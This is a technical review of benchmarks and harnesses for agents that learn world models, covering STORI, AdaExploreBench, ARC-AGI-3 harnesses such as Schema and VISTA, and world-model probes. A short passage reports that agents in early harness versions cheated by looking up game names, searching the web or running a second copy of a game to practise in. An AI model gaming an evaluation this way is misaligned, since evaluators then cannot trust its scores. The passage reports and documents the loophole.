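Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *Toward a Unified Benchmark and Taxonomy of Stochastic Environments*, sorted the causes of unpredictable results into five types and built a benchmark, STORI, that adds them to Atari games. The starting point is a deterministic game whose complete memory the agent can read. With T as that game's transition function, ε as a probability and g(s) as the screen image of state s, one can write the types as follows:

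- Corrupted actions: the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one. T′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) T(s′ | s, a) + ε × the average of T(s′ | s, b) over all actions b. In Boxing, the agent tries to punch and its boxer steps back.
- Random events: something happens that the agent's action did not cause. T′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) T(s′ | s, a) + ε E(s′ | s, a), where E gives the next state if the event occurs. In Breakout, the ball hits a block and bounces off without destroying it.
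- Drift: the dynamics change with time. T′ equals T₁ before step c and T₂ from then on. Breakout might begin normally and later start to cancel some of the hits.
- Indirect representation: the agent receives o = g(s) instead of s. All standard Atari games are of this type. A single image of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so many agents receive several frames at once.
- Missing information: the agent receives o = m(g(s)), where m removes part of the image, so different states can look identical. In Boxing, the opponent becomes invisible.

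Corrupted actions and random events both involve chance, but they affect planning differently. An agent whose actions may be corrupted benefits from staying where a wrong move does little harm. With random events, the agent's own moves remain reliable.

### DreamerV3 and STORM under uncertainty

Barsainyan and colleagues trained two agents that practise in a world model, DreamerV3 and STORM, with the Atari 100k budget of 100,000 steps. Their first version covered two games with two training runs per setting, and the October 2025 revision covers four games with three runs, using different random seeds. The table gives average scores and the spread between runs. Under "missing information", the ball in Breakout is invisible in part of the screen, the opponent in Boxing disappears 70% of the time, the tunnels in Gopher are invisible, and city blocks in BankHeist disappear from 75% of frames.

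| Game and agent | Ordinary game | Corrupted actions | Random events | Drift | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DreamerV3 | 60.7 ± 41.9 | 8.7 ± 0.3 | 13.8 ± 3.3 | 14.9 ± 1.7 | 10.7 ± 0.4 |
| Breakout, STORM | 24.2 ± 3.6 | 9.2 ± 1.7 | 16.4 ± 2.0 | 20.5 ± 2.9 | 12.1 ± 0.9 |
| Boxing, DreamerV3 | 84.2 ± 1.7 | 39.3 ± 6.8 | 43.0 ± 32.0 | 42.2 ± 35.5 | 56.5 ± 18.5 |
| Boxing, STORM | 86.2 ± 11.3 | 29.5 ± 15.4 | 54.7 ± 20.4 | 22.4 ± 3.5 | 52.7 ± 25.7 |
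| Gopher, DreamerV3 | 3,235 ± 444 | 1,137 ± 57 | 11,334 ± 14,761 | 2,191 ± 407 | 1,521 ± 451 |
| Gopher, STORM | 3,812 ± 2,432 | 1,304 ± 725 | 951 ± 188 | 2,315 ± 893 | 936 ± 107 |
| BankHeist, DreamerV3 | 562 ± 321 | 198 ± 21 | 664 ± 588 | 683 ± 477 | 850 ± 514 |
| BankHeist, STORM | 1,016 ± 148 | 128 ± 31 | 468 ± 508 | 268 ± 296 | 43 ± 23 |

Replacing actions at random 30% of the time cut the average score by more than half in all eight rows. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse world model, because even a perfect player with a perfect model would lose points if 30% of its actions were replaced at random.

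The same caution applies to random events in Breakout, where STORM kept 68% of its ordinary score and DreamerV3 kept only 23%. The game cancelled a quarter of the hits, so an agent that returned the ball as often as before would keep about 75% of its score. STORM's loss is therefore close to what the cancelled hits alone would cause.

#### What three runs can show

DreamerV3's measured fall in Breakout is much larger but less certain. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average. For DreamerV3 in ordinary Breakout, that gives 61 ± 104, so the 23% could easily be far off. STORM's smaller fall is more certain because its runs agreed more closely. Barsainyan and colleagues tested trained agents over 100 episodes, which gives a reliable score for each run but doesn't reduce the differences between runs.

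Three runs are enough to support the claim that corrupted actions hurt performance, since the effect appeared in every comparison, but they are too few to show which agent copes better with uncertainty in general or to rank the types of uncertainty in most of the games.

#### Scores that held or rose

Hiding the score and clock in Boxing made almost no difference (DreamerV3 scored 86.9 and STORM 85.2), presumably because neither display helps an agent choose its next punch. When the right half of the ring was often invisible, both agents learned to keep the opponent in the left half.

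DreamerV3's average in BankHeist rose from 562 to 850 when city blocks kept disappearing, though the runs varied too much to establish an improvement. The agent had learned to stay near the city gates and move between cities to rob the nearest banks, so it rarely needed to see the blocks. STORM explored inside the cities, and its score fell sharply. In Gopher, random events raised DreamerV3's average to 11,334, but the spread suggests that one run scored near 30,000 and two scored far lower. Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited a quirk in how they had implemented the events.

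These agents found ways to avoid the uncertainty, which is useful but doesn't require an accurate model of it.

The drift results provide little evidence about how agents handle changing rules. In all four games, the change hid part of the screen, which altered the observations but not the transition function. The change also came on a fixed schedule, after 300 steps in Breakout and Boxing and every 600 steps in the other two games. An agent that trains over many episodes can learn such a schedule, and one DreamerV3 run in Boxing learned to score before the opponent vanished.

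#### Did the models underestimate the randomness?

Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models directly. In BankHeist, they repeated one action for 1,000 steps in the ordinary game and in a version where the player has a 0.1% chance per step of jumping to another city. In DreamerV3's test, the jumps raised the variance of the game's states by 299, but the variance of the model's predictions rose by only 0.00465. In STORM's test, the increases were 324 and 0.01216.

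They conclude that the models underestimate variance by a factor of 300, but 300 is the size of the measured increase, not its ratio to the predicted one. Those ratios would be about 64,000 and 27,000, so large that a difference in units seems likely. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and image models usually receive them divided by 255, which divides the variance by 255². On that scale, an increase of 299 becomes 0.00460, almost exactly what DreamerV3 predicted. STORM's match is worse, because it predicted an increase of 0.0122 when the rescaled measurement is 0.0050. If the measurements and predictions did use different scales, they don't show that either model underestimated the randomness. The test would also contain only one jump on average, far too few to measure its effect reliably.

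Two other tests in BankHeist measured prediction errors. After the city blocks were hidden, errors rose about sevenfold for DreamerV3 and fivefold for STORM. Barsainyan and colleagues also compared, in six cases, predictions that started from a clear image with predictions that started from an image without the blocks. They concluded that DreamerV3 depends more on a clear start, but the evidence is weak because one case accounts for 87% of DreamerV3's average difference between the two kinds of start.

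### AdaExploreBench: drift without noise

STORI's agents could practise for 100,000 steps, but the language models tested in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had a single episode in which to learn a rule and then notice that it had changed. In one scenario, the agent supervises factory production. For each order, it can keep the current schedule, rearrange it, authorise overtime or move the work to another line. Eight numbers describe each order, including the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the line's output, but only three matter.

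The hidden rule combines those three numbers, x_j, into a value e. Each belongs to one of four families:

- Additive: e = b + Σ w_j x_j, so a high value on one number can make up for a low value on another.
- Conjunctive: e = min m_j, so the weakest condition decides.
- Disjunctive: e = max m_j, so one strong condition is enough.
- Lexicographic: e is the first m_j, in a fixed order of priority, that is clearly above or below zero. If none is, the last one decides.

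Here m_j = d_j(x_j − t_j) is how far the number x_j lies beyond its threshold t_j in the direction d_j, which is +1 or −1. The higher e is, the stronger the action that gives the highest reward.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see what all four actions would earn in each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the environment replaces one of the three relevant numbers and reverses the direction of another, without announcing it. The instructions describe the four families and state that the rule may change.

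The agent keeps the results of its probes, but the software removes completed cases and the chosen actions from its context, leaving only the rewards for those actions. The agent can therefore tell from a sudden drop in rewards that something is wrong, but not what. Calibrated accuracy compares those rewards with the best and worst possible, so random choices average 0 and perfect choices score 100.

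The results below cover 256 episodes per model. The last column measures how well an agent identified what had changed, taking into account both the changes it missed and those it wrongly reported.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
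| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

#### Do more probes help?

Models that probed more usually had higher calibrated accuracy. Across the eight models, the correlation was 0.92, almost the same as for change recognition (0.93). But Wang and colleagues stress that more exploration doesn't necessarily mean better results, and DeepSeek, which probed the most, finished third.

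When Wang and colleagues required models to probe before every batch, GPT-6 Luna's total number of probes rose from 23 to 68 and its score fell by 2.8 points. Across the seven models they tested this way, the average score fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Stronger models seem to both probe more and make better use of the answers.

Leaving the completed cases in the context helped much more, raising scores by 9.4 points on average. Removing drift added 6.2 points. These averages cover six models; including Qwen3.5-9B changes the gains to 10.3 and 5.3 points. The comparisons exclude Gemini-3.8-Flash, the leading model.

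Wang and colleagues infer that the models can learn from good evidence but are poor at choosing probes, although they acknowledge that they didn't measure probe quality. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the amount of evidence differs too. Forced probing added about 20 probes per episode, while an agent that keeps its completed cases can consult 88 of them by the last batch. Those cases also resemble the ones it still has to decide. However, a completed case shows only what the chosen action earned, while a probe shows the results of all four actions.

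Old evidence can also lower a model's score once the rule has changed. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse with its completed cases available, losing 3.9 points. With them, it made 17 probes instead of 42 and almost never repeated an old one, so it may have relied on cases that no longer applied.

#### Noticing the change

Six models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch after it, their average score fell by 26.9 points, and in the last two batches each model was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

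AdaExploreBench has no noise, so if an agent repeats an old probe and gets a different answer, the rule has changed. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per episode on average, and in 66% of episodes it described the rule identically before and after the change. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they tell agents to avoid repeating probes, and repeating one is the most direct test for a rule change. Most of the better models recognized changes better in episodes where they repeated more probes.

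Even when agents had the right evidence, they often updated only part of the rule. Across all models, they detected 33.5% of the changes to which numbers mattered but only 10.8% of the reversals in direction. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it identifies the correct direction both before and after the change.

GPT-6 Sol made this mistake in the factory. At first, a falling output trend required stronger action, and after the change a rising one did. Sol submitted two probes that differed only in the trend, and their results showed the new direction. It correctly identified the number that had become relevant, but kept the old direction for the trend even though the probes had shown the new one. In the next batch, it moved an order with a steeply falling trend to another line and earned −0.33, when rearranging the schedule would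 have earned 0.50.

### Noise and drift together

Few benchmarks combine noise with changing rules, partly because the combination makes agents harder to compare. *OdysseyArena* (2026) fixes its random elements in advance so that every agent faces the same sequence, and acknowledges that this leaves out environments that change during the interaction.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines noise, hidden state and changing rules in one test. The agent must collect three keys in a small grid and leave through a door, while seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Up to 20% of what it sees is wrong, and up to 10% of its moves fail. Some tiles follow hidden rules. For example, one kind produces a key half the time, but only if the agent has plenty of energy. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps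 to another cell every 50. Every 100 steps its controls change, for instance by becoming less reliable. Looking further or revealing hidden cells uses energy.

The table shows how often each model won, in percent, over 50 episodes per grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
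| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka note that the ranking changes with grid size, and suggest that each model's strategy suits some conditions better than others. Chance could explain much of this, because with 50 episodes a success rate near 40% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. They also describe GPT-5 mini as efficient because it took the fewest steps, but they counted steps only in episodes that a model won, so a model that wins mainly the easy episodes will look efficient.

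The results also provide less evidence about how models handle drift than the design suggests. On the smallest grid, the four better models needed an average of 23 to 43 steps to win, so many of these wins probably came before the first jump at step 50. Even on the largest grid, the averages were 42 to 85 steps, and the controls don't change until step 100.

The better models looked around and revealed cells mostly in the first few steps, then almost stopped. This saves energy, but hazards spread through the grid, so an early map soon becomes outdated.

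Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then varied one difficulty at a time with the others switched off, and found that moderate noise or frequent jumps sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won almost every episode with jumps every 10 steps. But each point in these comparisons is based on only five episodes. A model with a long-run win rate of 60% will win two or fewer of five episodes about 32% of the time, and four or more about 34% of the time. With so few episodes, we should expect the curves to rise and fall even if noise has no effect.

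*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests a similar combination with software tools. The agent has to discover what disguised tools do, while some actions fail at random and the mapping it has learned changes during the session. The agents in the study struggled to keep the parts of their model that still worked after a change, and often searched exhaustively even when their own map showed the next step.

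### Acting at stated probabilities

An agent in an uncertain environment sometimes needs to choose actions at random, as in Thompson sampling, but language models are bad at choosing actions with given probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini models by asking each one 1,024 times to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. Each model had at least one server that it almost never chose. An attacker who knew which server that was could target it and succeed 97% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the inspections were truly random.

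The models could explain what a uniform choice requires, and changing the sampling settings didn't correct the bias. But when Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1, large enough models converted it into a choice with the right probabilities. A harness could solve much of the problem by providing that number. The bias also matters for scoring a world model. An evaluator who estimates a language model's predictions by asking it to simulate an outcome many times may measure its bias in making random choices instead of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes. Asking for the probabilities directly avoids this problem.

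## Finding the cause of a failure: exploration, memory, model or planning

An agent experiments with the two switches, then has to light the lamp on its first try with as few switches on as possible. It turns on only A, and the lamp stays dark. This failure has at least four possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

| What went wrong | In the lamp example | What a researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
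| Exploration | The agent never tried A alone | The results of well-chosen tests |
| Memory | It tried A alone, but the result has dropped out of its context | The complete record |
| Model | It has the results but drew the wrong rule from them | The correct rule |
| Planning | It knows the rule but chose the wrong switches | A program that searches for the plan |

To find the cause, researchers can supply one part and run the agent again. An agent that is given the rules no longer has to explore, remember what it found, or infer the rules from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wins on DiG-bench rose from 18 to 69 when it was given the rules and goals, which made planning an unlikely cause of its earlier failures but left exploration, memory and inference as likely ones. Researchers can narrow the cause further by supplying only the evidence, as GX-Chen and colleagues did with blicket machines.

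The gains from fixing different parts of an agent don't simply add up. Suppose an agent gathers the right evidence half the time, remembers it half the time, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It succeeds in 25% of attempts. Fixing either fault raises this to 50%, and then fixing the other raises it to 100%, so whichever fault is fixed second seems to matter twice as much.

### Giving a model back what it has seen

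Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) added parts one at a time to GPT-5.6 Sol's harness and ran it on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in *VISTA*. The complete harness, also called VISTA, shows the model pictures of the game, stores every frame, and lets the model call up old frames and enlarge any part of them.

| Harness, each row adding to the one above | RHAE |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness, with text grids | 13.3 |
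| Pictures instead of text | 47.3 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.8 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 70.1 |
| All past frames stored, with tools to inspect them | 94.1 |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.0 |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so Sol was already capable of working out most of these games when it scored 13.3. Access to old frames raised the score by 24 points, which suggests that Sol had been losing evidence it needed. But the same tools also let Sol enlarge small details, so some of the gain may come from seeing better. Han and colleagues describe one game in which Sol retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct a map, and another in which it zoomed in on three small blocks to see which way they faced.

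The 34-point gain from pictures in the early versions may have come partly from fitting more of the history into the context, and not only from better perception. A text grid takes up roughly 4,000 tokens and a picture about 308. When Han and colleagues put the text grids back into the complete harness, the score stayed about the same. With that harness, halving the context to 100,000 tokens lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

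### Schema: a program the agent can test

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, has separate tools for building a model, checking it and planning with it, so researchers can remove each one. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a program that turns the screen into objects with properties and predicts what each action does to them. From its internal state z_t, the observation o_t and the action a_t, the program P computes a predicted observation and a new internal state: (ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t). The internal state holds whatever the current screen doesn't show.
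2. The harness replays the recorded history through the program and lists every wrong prediction. The model uses the list to revise the program, and the harness can then check the new version against all the old evidence.
3. The model sets a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it. The target can be the end of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule. Searching uses no actions in the game.
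4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest and reports the surprise to the model.

For example, in the game LS20 a program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the replay, the program predicted 138 of 139 transitions correctly. After the model added a rule for the tile that changes colours, all 139 matched, and a search found a 15-step route to the end of the level.

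Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the models' ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, which let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Public games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 of 25 |

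In ARC Prize's basic harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Schema, Fable 5 completed all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

### Removing Schema's parts

To find out what each part contributes, Zeng and colleagues ran reduced versions with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took humans the most actions.

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
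| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

An agent can plan badly even when its world model matches everything it has observed. Without the search tool, Opus 4.8 started level 5 of LS20 with a world-model program that passed all 252 checks. It still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system, because it worked out by hand when to meet a moving marker.

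The run without history checks shows a modelling failure. In AR25, a game with mirrors, the agent revised its program to fix a problem on level 3. The old program had got all 16 transitions on level 1 right, but the revised one got only one right. The agent still had a record of those transitions, but nothing checked the new program against it.

When the harness didn't stop a plan after a wrong prediction, the agent ignored new evidence. In LS20, it committed to a 43-action plan that relied on using the same refuelling station twice. The first action showed that a used station disappears, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

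The prose version scored higher than the version that has a program but doesn't stop at mistakes, even though a prose model can't be replayed or searched and so should lack nearly all of Schema's advantages. One possible reason is that a wrong program is especially harmful when it produces long plans that run uninterrupted.

The result could also be due to chance. Complete Schema with the same model averaged 84.8% on these ten games in the main evaluation, according to the published scores for each game, but 72.9% in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the gap, since no game in the main evaluation needed more than 956 actions to reach its last completed level. Unless some other setting changed, two runs of the same system differed by 12 points, which is more than the score appeared to drop without the history check. Both runs beat all four reduced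 versions, so the parts probably help, but we can't rank them from these data.

### DiG-bench and MazeBench

Schema also helped GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench. At maximum effort it won all 21, although the average over three runs was 20.3. The benefit depended on how much the model reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness, average wins | Schema, average wins |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
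| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

More reasoning seems to replace much of what the harness does. Battleday and colleagues found no benefit from more elaborate harnesses on DiG-bench, but they tested different harnesses and models.

In one game, P-3, the agent submits strings of letters to learn whether they satisfy a hidden rule, and then takes a quiz in which wrong answers cost lives. On level 3, the string "a" passed, so Astra's program required strings to end in "a". When "ba" failed, the program required them to start with "a" as well. Then "ac" passed, which ruled that out, and Astra proposed that a string needs more a's than b's. Before risking any lives, it tested "baa", "abba" and "cad", and the new rule predicted all three results. These tests were useful because the old and new rules disagree about strings such as "abba", which starts and ends in "a" but has equal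 numbers of a's and b's. Astra then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

MazeBench tests whether an agent can still use what it learned thousands of actions earlier. Jonathan and David Pappas released this three-dimensional world with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems in July 2026. In one 36-hour run with Schema, Astra collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 27,819 actions. It had 30 gems after 20,673 actions, compared with 23 for Astra in Codex.

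The top 50 human players have a median of 29 gems and 137 rooms, but they played for very different lengths of time. Twelve of them took between 20,000 and 35,000 actions. These twelve collected a median of 18 gems, and only one collected more than Schema's 33. This comparison somewhat understates human ability because it leaves out many of the best players, who played for far longer. The leaders collected 80 gems, and we can't tell from one run whether Schema would have got that far.

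The run shows that a program can preserve a rule. Around action 2,600, Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, after its context had been summarised at least 35 times, Astra reached a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to the program without changing any existing function and searched for a route. All 38 actions turned out as predicted. However, Astra may already have known about sliding ice from other video games, so this is better evidence of remembering a rule than of discovering one.

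### Do models only need the right harness?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. Their results support the first claim for the strongest models, because the weights didn't change, but it is less clear what makes a harness right.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent on the same 25 games. The first only had to keep a written description of each game, though it could still run code. The second also had to maintain a program. The third also received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth also got a fixed program structure and tools for replaying the history exactly.

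| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplifying | With replay too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program made no consistent difference. The version with replay came first every time, which would happen about one time in 256 if the four were equally good. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version, weighted by price. The sizes of the gaps are unreliable because each agent played each game once. In one run, the replay version scored 4.8 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in its other three runs.

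Moving from the weakest model setting to the strongest raised scores by 36 to 42 points, far more than any change of version did. GPT-5.4 was still not a strong player, even with a good harness.

The two studies' results for GPT-5.6 Sol are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the program is what matters. The table uses the slightly improved agents from Rodionov's follow-up.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra-high effort | Maximum effort |
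|---|---|---|
| Codex, as run by Zeng and colleagues | 57.4 | 62.3 |
| Schema | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Rodionov's text version | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| Rodionov's replay version | 99.0 | 98.8 |

The text version matched Schema without maintaining a program. Like the Codex baseline, it runs in Codex and keeps notes, but it scored about 34 points higher. The gap must come from some less prominent difference, such as the saved record of observations, the prompts after each level and each lost attempt, or the limits on play. VISTA, which also uses no program, scored 99.0 with Sol and 100 with Claude Opus 5. For the strongest models, keeping the evidence available seems to matter more than the form in which they write the rules.

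All of these scores are on public games. ARC Prize doesn't accept such scores as evidence of general ability, and the games could have leaked into a model's training data. Zeng and colleagues list training cutoffs before ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026 for the models they used on it, but ARC Prize had already described the game LS20 in its 2025 preview. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the high scores, because it should also have helped in the basic harness, where these models scored at most about 20%. It's harder to rule out that developers improved their harnesses by trial and error on the public games. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% with better memory was on unpublished games, so it is stronger evidence that harnesses matter in general.

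Agents with access to a computer can also cheat. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes earlier versions of the harness that leaked information. An agent could discover a game's name, search the web or start a second copy of the game to practise in. Rodionov closed these routes for the later experiments.

A small model can fail because its weights lack knowledge of how the environment works. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict the state that follows each action before training it by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, rose from 25.6% to 59.8%. The model didn't use these predictions to plan during the test, so the gain came from what it had learned in the extra training.

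### Passing the history check with the wrong rule

A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about new situations. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall so far has been in column 7. The rules "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the history equally well.

Their system, Memento 3, keeps a rulebook in ordinary language next to the program, and accepts a new program only if it reproduces the history exactly and the language model judges that it follows the rulebook. For two programs θ and θ′ that both pass the replay of the history H,

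p(θ | H) / p(θ′ | H) = p(θ) / p(θ′)

The check removes programs that are inconsistent with the history but doesn't help choose among the rest. Memento 3 picks the simpler one, which is a sensible guess, but simplicity isn't evidence that the program is correct.

An agent's own plans can prevent it from finding a mistake in its program. If the program correctly predicts the result of every action the agent takes while following those plans, the agent never sees an error. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the lamp needs both switches will always turn on both, and the lamp will always light. The failure is in exploration, because the agent never tries one switch alone, and no amount of replay would reveal the error.

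Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by keeping two models and choosing between their plans at random. The number of actions fell from 899 to 597 in the game wa30, but this is a single game with one run of each version. Removing the rulebook raised the total number of actions in three other games from 617 to 677, also with single runs. With one model, Memento 3 scored 100 on all 25 public games and used 44% as many actions as the human baseline.

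### Checking a program when outcomes are random

Schema's exact check assumes a deterministic environment. If a noisy lamp lights in 80% of tests where the switches satisfy the rule, a program that has the right rule and always predicts "lit" for those tests would have a 1% chance of predicting 20 of 20 correctly. Stopping a plan at the first wrong prediction also becomes impractical in a noisy environment. If each step of the 38-action route across the ice had a 2% chance of going differently, the harness would interrupt the plan more than half the time, even with a perfect model.

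The program would have to predict probabilities. The harness could then add up the program's logarithmic score over the whole history, instead of averaging it, to get a total S. If the program models the noisy lamp correctly, S should be about 72 bits for 100 tests that satisfy the rule, with a standard deviation of 8 bits. The harness could accept the program if S is between 56 and 88 bits, which corresponds to 12 to 28 dark results.

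That test alone would accept vague programs. A program that gives "lit" a 50% chance every time has an expected score of 100 bits and always scores exactly 100, so it always passes. The harness must therefore also compare programs and prefer the one with the lower S, as PoE-World and OneLife do when they fit their weights. It would interrupt a plan only after an outcome to which the program had given a very low probability, or one that made the plan unworkable. The search would also need to find responses to several possible outcomes instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

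When the rules change, a program with the correct new rule fails on transitions from before the change. A check against the whole history therefore rejects the program unless it also represents when the change happened.

Memento 3 had to relax its exact check in Atari Pong, where its full-frame predictions still contained errors in the drawing and in the paddles' movement. Zhao and colleagues used those errors to improve the model but judged the resulting controller by how well it played. The controller, which re-estimates the state of the game before every action, won all three test games 21–0. The researchers report that learning took 9,504 frames, compared with 400,000 for EfficientZero. Those 9,504 frames seem to exclude the trial games used to decide when learning could stop, because a single 21–0 win took at least 3,358 actions, or about 13,400 frames.

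### What competent behaviour proves

Schema's model is in a readable file. For agents without such a file, researchers have to estimate the model from behaviour. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, described in the first section, bounds the error of such an estimate. If the noisy lamp lights with probability 0.8 and an agent handles 101 subgoals with a failure rate of 0.1, researchers can estimate that probability to within 0.06. With 11 subgoals and the same failure rate, the bound is 0.19. With 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 0.5, it is 0.08. The number of subgoals matters more than the failure rate because the agent is betting on how often the lamp will light, and over many tries that frequency is close to the true probability, as in a long series of coin tosses.

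The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Many games violate the last assumption. In LS20, for example, a used refuelling station doesn't come back unless the level restarts.

Few real agents are equally good at all goals, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the general guarantee with a separate one for each transition. It defines goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, so competence at those goals is informative about the transition even if the agent fails at others. The proof by Richens and colleagues itself uses only a small, specific set of simple goals.

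To apply the theorem to an agent that learns in context, one could stop the agent after it explores, copy it along with its history, and give each copy a different goal. Each copy's first action commits it to one side of the bet, so it can't correct a bad choice by learning along the way. If the copies did well enough, the weights and the history together would have to contain the transition probabilities. The result wouldn't show how much of that information came from the history and how much from training.

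Current benchmarks fall far short of this test. ARC-AGI-3 has one goal per level, and AutumnBench has three tasks per environment. A high score on either is evidence of a world model, but it isn't proof under the theorem.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

Research on systems trained to predict sequences seems to suggest the opposite. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested models trained on taxi routes and on games of Othello, a board game. One test replaced some of a model's moves with other legal ones. An Othello model trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly after these changes, but one trained on championship games failed immediately, presumably because those games had not prepared it for the unusual positions.

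Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts well uses the state of its world when it learns something new. Their "inductive bias probe" trains the model further on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state, then checks its answers on new inputs. A model that uses the state should give the same answer for inputs in the same state and usually give different answers for inputs in different states.

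Researchers first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. The search instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law.

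That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the first model could learn little about the masses from the paths, while the comparison model had access to them. But not having the masses doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

In Othello, the models often reconstructed the wrong board but one with the right set of legal moves. Training on games had taught them to group together positions with the same legal moves, which is enough for predicting what move may come next. The probe also found that this training didn't help the transformer treat equivalent positions alike, with a score of 0.703 compared with 0.708 for an untrained network. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.843 to 0.624. (In both cases, 1 is perfect.)

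These findings don't contradict the theorem, because the two groups mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues mean accurate transition probabilities. The orbit model predicts the next positions extremely well, so it has something close to that. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a model applies the same underlying state to new questions, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The orbit and Othello results also don't show that language-model agents can't discover laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the question was whether models have so far progressed from predictions to world models, not whether they can. The orbit and Othello models learned by adjusting their weights to predict recorded sequences. An agent working in context can instead run an experiment, write down a rule and reject it after one unexpected result, as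 Astra did in P-3.

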